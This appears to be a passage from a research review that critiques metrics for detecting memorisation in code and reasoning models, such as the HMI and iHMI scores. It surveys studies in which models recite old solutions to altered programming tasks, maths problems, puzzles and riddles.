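Other researchers report how many programs exceed a fixed similarity threshold. Meeus and colleagues use a threshold of 0.75, and *E2E-SWE* (2026) uses two thresholds. *E2E-SWE* is a benchmark in which AI agents build whole software projects from a specification. Each project is based on a public code repository that the models may have seen in training. To measure similarity, the researchers split each program into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and calculate the share of sequences in the agent's program that also occur in the original repository.

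Three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, each exceeded 50% overlap on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, and 75% on 8 to 13. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. These counts distinguish a model that copies heavily on a few tasks from one that shares a little code on all of them. As with nearby tasks, high overlap was far from guaranteeing that the program worked.

A cut-off also has drawbacks, because its level is partly arbitrary and a program just above it counts fully while one just below it doesn't count at all. Reporting results at two or more levels, as *E2E-SWE* does, makes them less dependent on one choice. Zhang and colleagues could do the same by giving the share of solved tasks on which a model fails with a similarity above, say, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

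### Correct answers are similar too

A cut-off would not solve the more basic problem that a correct adaptation is also highly similar to the old solution. In the `heapq` task, changing `nlargest` to `nsmallest` replaces one token out of 55, so the edit similarity is 1 − 1/55 = 0.982. The correct program would even exceed the stricter level in *E2E-SWE*, because 34 of its 44 runs of 12 tokens (77%) also occur in the old solution.

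The table compares three answers written as illustrations, not produced by a model. In the third, the program correctly finds the k smallest numbers but returns only those, although the task also asks for the full list.

| Program for the k-smallest task | Tests | Edit similarity to old solution | Edit similarity to new solution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recites `nlargest` | Fails | 1.000 | 0.982 | +0.018 |
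| Changes it to `nsmallest` | Passes | 0.982 | 1.000 | −0.018 |
| Changes it to `nsmallest`, returns one list | Fails | 0.945 | 0.964 | −0.018 |

HMI includes the similarity of correct programs in Sim, so good adaptations make a model's other failures look worse. Suppose two models each solve ten original tasks but fail two of the nearby versions. Model A passes eight by adapting the old code (similarity 0.9) and fails two with unrelated programs (similarity 0.1). Model B passes eight with fresh programs (similarity 0.1) and fails two by reciting the old solution (similarity 0.9).

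| | Sim | RAD | HMI | iHMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: adapts well, unrelated failures | 0.74 | 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.02 |
| Model B: fresh solutions, recited failures | 0.26 | 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.18 |

HMI ranks the two models in the wrong order. Model A's HMI is almost three times model B's, although only model B recites old solutions when it fails. Multiplying by RAD prevents a model that never fails from getting a high HMI, but a model that adapts well on most tasks and fails a few for reasons other than memorisation can still get one.

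iHMI gets this case right because programs that pass add nothing to it. It still can't separate the two failures in the `heapq` table. The recited program has an edit similarity of 1.000 and the failed adaptation has 0.945, so both count as failures under very high similarity. In the second program, though, the model has understood the change from largest to smallest and made a mistake somewhere else.

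The March 2025 score corrected for this by subtracting similarity to the new solution, so it reflected which of the two reference solutions the program was closer to. With edit similarity in the `heapq` task, the subtraction gives a positive value only for the recited program. The current index measures similarity only to the old solution.

Restoring the subtraction would help correct the direction of the error more than its size. A program's distances to the two reference solutions can't differ by more than the distance between those solutions. For `heapq`, the solutions are one token apart, so the difference is at most 0.018. Under a structural measure that ignores function names, the two solutions are identical, so the difference is always zero.

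In the March 2025 results, the difference reached 0.395 in the Llama example, which was possible only because many of the new solutions were quite unlike the old ones. GPT-4o wrote the new solutions under instructions to change the logic and structure of the code. A nearby task made with a smaller edit is a better test of whether a model detects the change, but it makes similarity less useful for telling whether the model recited or adapted.

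Running each failed program on the *old* task's tests would still distinguish the two failures, because only the `nlargest` program would pass. An index could then give full weight to failed programs that solve the old task, regardless of their similarity to the reference solution.

HMI also lacks a baseline, such as the unexposed model that Meeus and colleagues used. The programs that other models write for the same nearby task could be a rough substitute. If ten models from different developers all write programs with a similarity of 0.8 to the old solution, the task probably explains most of the resemblance. If nine of the programs have a similarity of 0.3 and one has 0.8, the higher similarity needs another explanation. But models from different developers may share training data, so agreement between them wouldn't rule out memorisation.

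### Changing the similarity measure

The index weights AST and edit similarity equally. Zhang and colleagues check how much the choice of measures and weights matters by recalculating the index with other similarity functions and other weights. They present the results as charts and give no correlation coefficient for how closely the alternatives agree.

Agreement between the alternatives would be weaker support for the index than it may seem, because changing the weights leaves RAD untouched. If w is the weight on AST similarity, then

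$$\text{HMI}_w = \text{RAD} \times \left[w \cdot \overline{\text{AST}} + (1-w) \cdot \overline{\text{Edit}}\right],$$

where the bars stand for averages over all the nearby tasks. A model with a RAD of zero has an HMI of zero under any weights. Other models change places only if their average similarities differ enough to outweigh the difference in RAD.

Suppose one model has an average AST similarity of 0.3, an average edit similarity of 0.2 and a RAD of 0.4. A second model has averages of 0.4 and 0.3 and a RAD of 0.2. As w goes from 0 to 1, the first model's HMI rises from 0.08 to 0.12, and the second's from 0.06 to 0.08. The first model ranks higher at every w because its greater loss of accuracy, measured by RAD, outweighs the second model's higher similarity on both measures.

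iHMI could be more sensitive to the choice of measure, since similarity then determines how much each individual failure counts. But every alternative that compares the model's program only with the old solution has the same blind spot. It will give a high score to a program that changes `nlargest` to `nsmallest`, because almost all of the old code is still there.

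## What has the score shown about code models?

Several years before HMI existed, researchers had noticed the failure it summarises. In *Codex Hacks HackerRank*, Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's Codex 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a website where programmers practise and compete. Codex solved 111 of them without any worked examples. The researchers then changed the goal of 20 problems, and Codex failed 17 of these variants. For example, when they changed a problem from adding the numbers in a set to multiplying them, Codex wrote the same program as before, which still calculated the sum.

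Codex had failed only four of the 115 originals, so it must have solved at least 16 of these 20. Its accuracy on them therefore fell by more than 80%. Karmakar and colleagues report that it often returned the original solution, but they don't say how often, so some of the 17 failures may have had other causes.

Another of their experiments makes recall a likely explanation for at least some of the failures. They took 88 problems whose first sentence doesn't state the goal, and gave Codex only that sentence. It still wrote a complete, correct solution to 33 of them. In one case, the sentence mentioned only that a Dr John Wesley has a spreadsheet of students' IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that calculates the average mark and reads its input in the format HackerRank specifies. Even a programmer who guessed the goal from that sentence could hardly have guessed the format.

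Codex also failed variants of a problem that it probably hadn't memorised. It solved a HumanEval task that asks for the logical operation XOR, but failed when the task asked for NAND or XNOR instead. OpenAI had kept HumanEval out of the training data, so a model can fail a variant of a task without having trained on the original.

In the same year, Lai and colleagues included altered tasks in DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science problems. Zhang and colleagues describe the edits as changing what the reference solution does without making the task harder. The nearby tasks used for HMI are meant to do the same.

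### Model size and benchmark

For the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues calculated HMI for two series of Qwen-2.5 models, one general and one specialised in code. Each series has six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The researchers tested the models as Alibaba released them, on every task in both benchmarks and one nearby version of each task.

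| Parameters | MBPP+, general | MBPP+, code | BigCodeBench, general | BigCodeBench, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.0722 | 0.0615 | Below threshold | 0.1778 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.0600 | 0.0500 | 0.1444 | 0.1630 |
| 3 billion | 0.0185 | 0.0328 | 0.1403 | 0.1630 |
| 7 billion | 0.0240 | 0.0373 | 0.1296 | 0.1477 |
| 14 billion | 0.0113 | 0.0313 | 0.0841 | 0.1237 |
| 32 billion | 0.0000 | 0.0354 | 0.1143 | 0.1178 |

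On MBPP+, the general models' HMI falls from 0.0722 to zero as they get larger. On BigCodeBench, it stays between about 0.08 and 0.14 from 1.5 billion parameters upwards. The MBPP+ trend is clear, but the differences between neighbouring sizes mean little. The 14-billion-parameter model's score comes from a loss of 11 tasks out of 378. The 3-billion and 7-billion models lost 24 and 22, so the slight rise in HMI between them doesn't come from a greater loss of accuracy.

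Larger models solve many more of BigCodeBench's nearby tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter general model solved 22.8% of the original tasks and 9.6% of the nearby ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model solved 44.0% and 27.0%. But even the larger model lost more than a third of its accuracy on the nearby tasks. GPT-5's wording probably explains only a little of this loss. When GPT-5 reworded the original BigCodeBench tasks without changing their meaning, the general models lost an average of 5.4% of their accuracy, compared with 45.9% on the nearby tasks.

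Earlier studies of overlap often found more memorisation in larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that similarity to the old solutions often stayed high or rose with size, so a measure based only on similarity might have supported the same conclusion. But HMI mostly fell because the larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy.

HMI scores are higher on BigCodeBench, probably because its tasks are harder. Their programs often combine several library functions and must follow detailed instructions about outputs and errors, so there are more ways to get an altered task wrong. The two benchmarks also contain different mixes of edits, but this doesn't explain the difference in scores. Zhang and colleagues give HMI for four types of edit on both benchmarks, and for each type, every Qwen model with reported scores has a higher HMI on BigCodeBench.

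### Code-specialised models and other families

Code-specialised models write programs that are closer to the old solutions than those of general models. On BigCodeBench their average similarity is 0.3237, compared with 0.2670 for the general models. Zhang and colleagues describe the accompanying increase in HMI as slight, giving averages of 0.1367 for the code models and 0.1142 for the general ones. Those averages don't match the values for individual models, which are a better guide. The code model has the higher HMI at all five sizes where both have a score, by between 0.0035 (at 32 billion parameters) and 0.0396 (at 14 billion).

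On MBPP+, the code models' HMI stops falling at about 0.03, while the general models' HMI falls to zero. Specialising in code therefore didn't make the larger models better at adapting to changed tasks, at least by this measure.

Meta's Llama models have similar scores to the Qwen models on BigCodeBench but much lower scores on MBPP+. The two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, each use 17 billion parameters to process a token, selected from 16 groups, or "experts", in Scout and 128 in Maverick.

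| Model | MBPP+ originals solved | MBPP+ HMI | BigCodeBench originals solved | BigCodeBench HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.3% | 0.0020 | 30.8% | 0.0947 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 69.8% | 0.0000 | 41.8% | 0.0884 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.1% | 0.0023 | 40.6% | 0.0916 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 77.5% | 0.0082 | 48.6% | 0.0932 |

A model doesn't have to be strong to have a low HMI on MBPP+. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer original tasks than the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (55.3% against 68.5%), but its HMI is less than a tenth as high. On BigCodeBench, the four Llama models have almost the same HMI, although Maverick solved more than 1.5 times as many tasks as the 8-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues see the fall from 0.0947 to 0.0884 within Llama 3.1 as consistent with the Qwen trend, but such a small difference between only two models is weak support.

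### Which edits produce the highest scores?

For each type of edit, the table shows the average published score across the Qwen models that have one. It leaves out types with fewer than 50 tasks in a benchmark.

| Type of edit | MBPP+, general | MBPP+, code | BigCodeBench, general | BigCodeBench, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component swap | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.109 | 0.131 |
| Constraint change | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.125 | 0.152 |
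| Data transformation | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.130 | 0.163 |
| Logic reversal | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.154 | 0.152 |
| Workflow modification | Too few tasks | Too few tasks | 0.111 | 0.133 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that high scores are concentrated in constraint changes and data transformations. This is true on MBPP+, but on BigCodeBench the types have much closer scores, and logic reversals have the highest average among the general models.

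A model with a low overall score can still be weak on one type of edit. The 14-billion-parameter general model has an HMI of 0.0113 on MBPP+, but its score for constraint changes is 0.0573. In that category, it solved 55 of the original tasks and 42 of the nearby ones. On logic reversals, it solved 49 original tasks and 55 nearby ones. This gain offset nearly half of the loss on constraint changes in the benchmark's total.

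Logic reversals may be easier for larger models on MBPP+ because a word such as "smallest" makes the change obvious, while a new constraint may be a detail in the middle of a sentence. But the constraint changes may also have made the tasks harder. The published difficulty ratings are for whole benchmarks, so they can't show whether they did.

The high scores for logic reversal on BigCodeBench come from only 50 tasks. The 14-billion-parameter general model solved 22 of the originals and 14 of the nearby versions, a relative loss of 36%. Solving three more of the nearby versions would have reduced the loss to 23%.

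### Training on solutions or on test results

Further training can change HMI a lot without changing accuracy much. Zhang and colleagues compared two methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model on tasks paired with their reference solutions. It makes the exact text of each solution more probable.
- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own programs. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. PPO makes rewarded programs more likely, while limiting how far the model moves from a reference copy.

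The researchers applied each method separately to the same starting model. They trained on four fifths of BigCodeBench and tested on the remaining 228 tasks and their nearby versions. They didn't use MBPP+ for this because its test portion has only 78 tasks.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Original tasks solved | HMI |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 59 of 228 (25.9%) | 0.0717 |
| After SFT | 63 of 228 (27.6%) | 0.1816 |
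| After PPO | 61 of 228 (26.8%) | 0.0801 |

SFT multiplied HMI by about 2.5, while PPO raised it only slightly. In the experiment's two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one general and one specialised for code, SFT also raised HMI substantially, while PPO left it near or below its starting level.

Most of the rise in Llama's score comes from greater similarity to the old solutions, although the model hadn't trained on them. Coding style could explain this without harmful memorisation. SFT teaches a model the style of BigCodeBench's reference solutions, which would bring its programs closer to other solutions from the same benchmark. PPO doesn't reward style, so it has no such direct effect.

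The comparison is therefore good evidence that SFT makes a model's programs more like the benchmark's. It is much weaker evidence about accuracy, since differences of two to four solved tasks could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models and training settings they tested, and don't claim that PPO is better in general.

They also measured the two Qwen models at three stages of SFT. The middle stage has the lowest *validation loss*, which means the model gives reference solutions outside its training set their highest probability. Developers often stop training around this point.

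| Stage of SFT | General 7B: originals solved | General 7B: HMI | Code 7B: originals solved | Code 7B: HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 82 (36.0%) | 0.1540 | 82 (36.0%) | 0.1537 |
| Lowest validation loss | 86 (37.7%) | 0.1733 | 93 (40.8%) | 0.1864 |
| Late | 90 (39.5%) | 0.1795 | 97 (42.5%) | 0.2216 |

From the early to the middle stage, HMI rose proportionally faster than accuracy in both models. After that, each model solved four more tasks, an increase of just over 4%, while HMI rose by 19% in the code model but by less than 4% in the general one. The claim that late training adds little accuracy and disproportionately more HMI therefore holds only for the code model.

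Zhang and colleagues suggest using HMI to help choose which stage of a model to keep. The code model's late stage solves four more tasks but has a clearly higher HMI, so a developer would have to decide whether the gain justifies the rise. A developer who compared only accuracy would pick the late stage without seeing this trade-off.

### Newer models and harder changes

The Qwen and Llama models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best code models of late 2026. Some evidence covers newer models, but it comes from different tests and scores.

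*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on altered programming-contest problems. Each alteration is meant to make the old algorithm wrong or too slow. For example, a problem might give a fixed list of numbers and ask for the sums of many stretches of it. A program can calculate running totals once, then find each sum with a single subtraction. If the altered problem lets the numbers change between questions, each change makes some of the stored totals wrong. Recalculating them every time could take too long, so the program needs a different data structure.

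Song and colleagues accept an altered problem only if the original reference solution fails its tests. This check, which Zhang and colleagues don't report making, removed 347 of 1,212 candidates.

The researchers tested both models on 52 problems with three kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt and, for the altered problems, the share of wrong programs that reused the old algorithm.

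| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.4: solved | GPT-5.4: old algorithm | Opus 4.5: solved | Opus 4.5: old algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, direct request | 92.3% | | 86.5% | |
| Altered, direct request | 55.8% | 19.2% | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| Altered, reason before coding | 69.9% | 18.1% | 74.1% | 9.2% |
| Altered, similar source problem supplied | 70.7% | 27.5% | 72.1% | 17.7% |

Both models did much worse on the altered problems. The drops of 30 percentage points or more are well outside the margin of error, which is about 13 points for a success rate near 56% on 52 problems. But over 80% of the wrong programs written in response to a direct request didn't reuse the old algorithm, so most of these failures don't look like recitation.

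Many of the failures were probably due to the difficulty of the altered problems. Only 27% of the altered problems need the same class of algorithm as the original, and success fell as the new algorithm became less like the old one. These edits are harder than those used for HMI, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

Giving both models a similar source problem helped them solve more of the altered problems, but it also increased the share of failures that reused the old algorithm. A model can therefore stick to an old method because its prompt suggests that method, not only because of what it learned in training.

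Old algorithms were more common among 400 failed programs written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which Song and colleagues reviewed manually. They classed 42.3% as uses of the old algorithm, 21.8% as too slow and 9.0% as ordinary coding errors. Their main comparison gives GPT-4o a much lower rate of reuse, 19.7%. Its success rate on altered problems also varies, from 50.0% in one comparison to 72.7% in another, apparently because some results come from a pilot set of 11 problems. The figures for the older models are therefore rough.

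GPT-4o's results by year are some evidence that it had more exposure to the older problems. It solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 but 63.8% of those from 2024, while its success on the altered versions hardly changed (44.2% and 40.7%). A difference in difficulty explains this less well, because the altered 2024 problems should then have been harder too, although the alterations may have been difficult enough to hide other differences.

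*UniCode* (2025) describes a similar test with 132 new problems based on older contest tasks. Models' performance fell by 31.2% on average. In one original task, the program must find the subset of a list with the largest product. The list has fewer than 13 numbers, so the program can try every subset. The new problem fixes the size of the subset and allows up to 200 numbers. Some models still tried every combination, although there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 100 numbers from 200. *UniCode* attributes such failures to models returning to the logic of the original task. But a programmer who had never seen the original might also start by trying every combination, so this example is weak evidence of recall.

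On *E2E-SWE*, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, both newer than Opus 4.5, sometimes reproduced large parts of existing repositories. The benchmark doesn't include altered versions of its tasks, so the overlap doesn't show whether either model would repeat old code when a task requires something different.

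## Do models recite old answers in mathematics and puzzles?

The answer to a maths problem or puzzle is often a single number or word, so the old answer is easier to recognise than it is in code. But a match can be a coincidence, and a model that follows the old method can reach a wrong answer that differs from the old one.

### Changed numbers and changed methods

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models on the 279 problems in MATH-Perturb. Each model attempted the original problems, versions with simple edits that leave the original method usable, and versions with hard edits that make it unusable. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracies are now mainly of historical interest.

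| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Wrong answers to hard versions that match the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

Simple edits lowered scores by no more than about 7 percentage points, except for MetaMath-13B, which fell from 21.2% to 7.5%. This is good evidence against the crudest form of recitation, in which a model recognises a problem and writes down a stored answer, because that answer would be wrong once the numbers changed.

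Every model except MetaMath-13B scored 10 to 25 points lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones. The hard versions also need harder mathematics, so the wrong answers are more informative about recitation than the drop is. Across the 18 models, between 3% and 16% of the wrong answers to hard versions matched the old answer.

Repeats of the old answer make up the largest share of errors among the strongest models, and Huang and colleagues expect memorisation to become the next bottleneck as models improve. The counts support this prediction less, since Llama-3.1-8B repeated the old answer 18 times and o1-mini only 9 times. Repeats are a larger share of o1-mini's errors because it made far fewer errors of other kinds.

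Huang and colleagues also read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models, comparing them with correct solutions to the easier versions. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. Most of the failures had other causes, such as slips in algebra, missed cases or gaps in knowledge. With samples this small, 8 such errors in 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 19% to 64%, so the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

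For o1-mini, 40% is well above the 15% of wrong answers that match the old one, partly because a solution can follow the old problem without reaching its answer. One original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy

$$\lfloor n^2/4 \rfloor - \lfloor n/2 \rfloor^2 = 2,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The answer is 5. The hard version replaces 4 with 9 and 2 with 3 inside the brackets, and asks only for the *smallest* n, which is 10. In the published solution, o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 both satisfy the new equation, then gave both. It solved the problem in 15 of 20 attempts and made this mistake in the other five.

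Huang and colleagues attribute the mistake to memory of what the original problem asked for. That is possible, but many maths problems ask for all solutions, so o1-mini may generally tend to list them. It also did the new mathematics correctly, which it couldn't have done by reciting the old solution.

The problem about three presenters at a round table is a clearer case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the hard version as if the order of the presenters didn't matter and gave the old answer, 1/12. Over 20 attempts, though, it solved the problem ten times and made this mistake only three times. A single attempt can't establish whether a model can adapt, since the same model may reuse the old solution in one attempt and work out the new one in the next.

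Huang and colleagues compared each response that ended in the old answer with the model's response to the original problem. Only one pair was identical, and it came from a small model, Gemma-2-9b. The other responses contained new working that ignored or misunderstood the changed condition. Researchers who applied "failure under high similarity" to the full text of these solutions would classify most of them as generic failures, even though the final answer was the old one.

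Huang and colleagues then gave the models the original problem and its solution as an example before the hard version. With the example, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed without it, but failed 24 it had solved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 57 and lost 27. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the old solution misleading the models, much as a similar source problem made GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 reuse old algorithms more often. Some of the losses must be due to chance, because these models' results on a single problem vary between attempts.

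### Edits that make a problem easier

If a model fails a problem after an edit that makes it easier, greater difficulty can't explain the failure. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) took simple problems from websites, mostly brain teasers and children's reasoning puzzles, and changed one condition in each so that the old method no longer applied. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese.

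In the original version of one problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours and 18 minutes. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet, but the question is still how long they take to meet. OpenAI's o1 failed the altered version in Chinese and in an English translation.

The table gives average scores over five attempts at each text problem, with GPT-4o as the judge. For the last column, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the wording literally.

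| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.3% | 13.2% | 13.5% |

The average drop was 52 points, far larger than in MATH-Perturb. The instruction tests whether scores drop because models treat the changed condition as a typing error and answer the question the user seemed to mean. This probably explains part of the drop, since o1 gained 11 points with the instruction. But the average gap with it was still 47 points, so this can't explain the whole drop unless the models didn't follow the instruction.

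The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* problems, from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often interpreted wording too strictly. For example, a model asked whether a game was fair might respond with questions about the definition of fairness instead of a definite answer.

Another possibility is that models treat every question as if it has an answer. Of the altered text problems, 32 have no solution, and o1 recognised this only 13.75% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 3.1% of the time. A model that does this could fail the problem about the cars without having seen the original. But the unsolvable problems don't account for most of the drop. o1's score on the other 126 altered problems works out at about 34%, still far below its 86% on the originals.

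Editing images had a similar effect, with o1's score falling from 90.2% to 18.6%. Many of the originals were famous optical illusions, and Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models were much more likely than Claude to identify the illusion in their responses. OpenAI's models also did better than Claude on the originals and worse on the altered versions, which fits the idea that recognising a familiar item can lead a model to miss what has changed.

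RoR-Bench marks answers only as right or wrong, so it doesn't show how often the models gave the old answer. The claim of "recitation" in the paper's title depends on individual examples and on how little of each problem changed.

### Does "phantom recall" have a rate?

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) define phantom recall as confidently reproducing a memorised solution, or a spurious rationale, that no longer fits the altered puzzle. They made 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles and tested eleven models. The models were nearly perfect on the originals, but o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

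In one variant, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the familiar version, the lions haven't eaten for years, so they are dead and the room is safe. One model's answer was still the lions, on the grounds that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be a threat. Real lions would still be dangerous after three days without food, so recitation of the old answer is a very plausible explanation.

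A variant about ants is less convincing evidence. In the original, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4. In the variant, "All the ants randomly pick the clockwise direction", so all three go the same way and the chance is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude each answered 3/4. But picking one given direction "randomly" is odd, and one of the responses explicitly reinterprets the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", as a person might well do.

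Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that phantom recall and over-elaborate reasoning dominate the errors, but they don't report how often either occurs. Their error classification labels each step of a solution by whether its premise and conclusion are sound, and has no category for phantom recall. A step that relies on the old puzzle could be labelled "evidence misrepresentation" or "unsupported assumption", but so could many mistakes unrelated to memory. The accuracies therefore show that the variants were difficult for these models, while the evidence for recitation comes from examples.

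The choice of variants can also exaggerate the problem. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), people edited famous puzzles to make the solution trivial. They were told to check that large models still gave the old solution or answer, and to edit the puzzle again if the models didn't. This is a good way to collect examples of recitation, but the failure rate on puzzles selected for failure can't show how common recitation is.

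### Riddles with the trick removed

Some models from 2026 fail in the same way, at least when they answer without reasoning at length first. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on altered versions that need no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the solution is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

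| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The human results show that the altered riddles aren't hard. They also make it unlikely that the wording misleads people as much as it misleads models, a possibility that RoR-Bench doesn't control for.

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of their answers relied on a trick or some other non-literal reading. This figure measures recitation more directly than accuracy does, but it is probably too high, because Fascendini and colleagues don't separate answers that repeat the old solution, such as that Friday is a horse, from answers that invent a different trick and so only follow the general pattern that riddles have tricks.

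The models also differed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops. Gemini answered most of the altered riddles literally. Every other model answered more than a third of the altered riddles as if they contained a trick.

None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, and earlier evidence on whether such reasoning helps is mixed. Extended reasoning made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RoR-Bench, but o3 solved twice as many of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzle variants as GPT-4o, although those two models differ in other ways too. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares famous probability paradoxes with versions that disguise the story but mostly keep the structure. Performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions, and the weakest models, such as GLM 5 and Grok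 4, didn't reason step by step first. The riddle results may therefore overstate how often the same models would fail with more time to reason.

### When the same memory helps

Fascendini and colleagues also measured whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more strongly a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43, where 1 means no relationship) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76).

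This is the most direct evidence that recall contributes to these failures, because it links memory of a particular text to failure on its altered version. The link is still a correlation, and altered versions of the best-known riddles may be harder for some other reason. If recall is the cause, the same memory that helps a model answer one question hurts it on another that differs by a word. The memory is then harmful when it doesn't match what the task requires, and the amount of harm depends on how often people ask the altered question.

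Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, found a similar reversal within individual steps of reasoning. They studied OLMo 2 13B, an open model, with a searchable index of training text. For each token the model writes, their method, STIM, takes the 20 most probable candidates for that position and looks up how often each one occurs in the training text together with a given piece of context. The score is the rank correlation between the two:

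$$\text{score} = \rho\,(\text{probability of each candidate},\ \text{frequency with that context}).$$

A score near 1 means the model assigns the highest probabilities to the tokens that were most common in that context during training. Li and colleagues calculate the score for three kinds of context: the words immediately before the token, influential words in the question, and influential words in the model's own earlier working. They take the highest of the three scores.

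In one example, the model had to count how many times a fruit appears in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The score for the words immediately before the 5 was 0.81, because "appearing 5" is common in the training text. The score for the question was only 0.03, which suggests that the list had little influence on the number.

The researchers compared ordinary tasks with unusual versions of them. In the unusual versions, arithmetic problems had larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers; lists contained rarer fruits; and book titles needed a capital only on the last word. Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones on the ordinary tasks, but lower scores on the unusual tasks. A common continuation is often right when the task is also common, but tends to cause errors when the task is rare.

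Accuracy on school maths problems also fell, from 82.0% to 25.6%, but the unusual versions were harder as well as rarer, so memorisation can't explain the whole drop. A high score means that the model followed the frequencies in its training data, not necessarily that it recalled a particular text.

On the paper's ordinary maths problems, the words immediately before the token had the highest of the three scores for 67% of the wrong tokens. One of the three must always be highest, so this doesn't mean that memorisation caused 67% of the errors. Checking whether the scores can locate mistakes is a better test. In steps that contained an error, the token with the highest score was wrong 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random, so the scores are informative, but the highest one usually falls on a correct token.

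Training can also produce memorisation and ability together. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on Knights and Knaves puzzles, usually 1,000 for each number of people in the puzzle. The researchers chose the training puzzles, so they knew which ones the models had seen. LiMem, the share of puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not when altered, reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. It was generally lower on puzzles that the models hadn't trained on, as expected if it reflects memorisation.

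When the researchers swapped the roles so that knights lie, Llama solved almost none of the puzzles and its LiMem rose to about 80%. The usual meaning of "knight" may explain some of this change.

Yet the models also got better at new puzzles. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles that gave only the final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. There are about 10²⁴ possible puzzles of that size, so it can't have solved the new ones by looking up stored answers.

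Llama improved even when every training answer was wrong about at least one person. Most of those answers were still right about somebody, which may have been enough to learn from. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve under the same conditions, but it did when at most half of the answers were wrong.

Xie and colleagues also looked for signs of this ability inside Llama. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly, and much better than it could before training. But they tested the classifier on the same 400 statements they used to fit it, so overfitting may explain part of its accuracy. The results on new puzzles are stronger evidence that the model had learned to reason.

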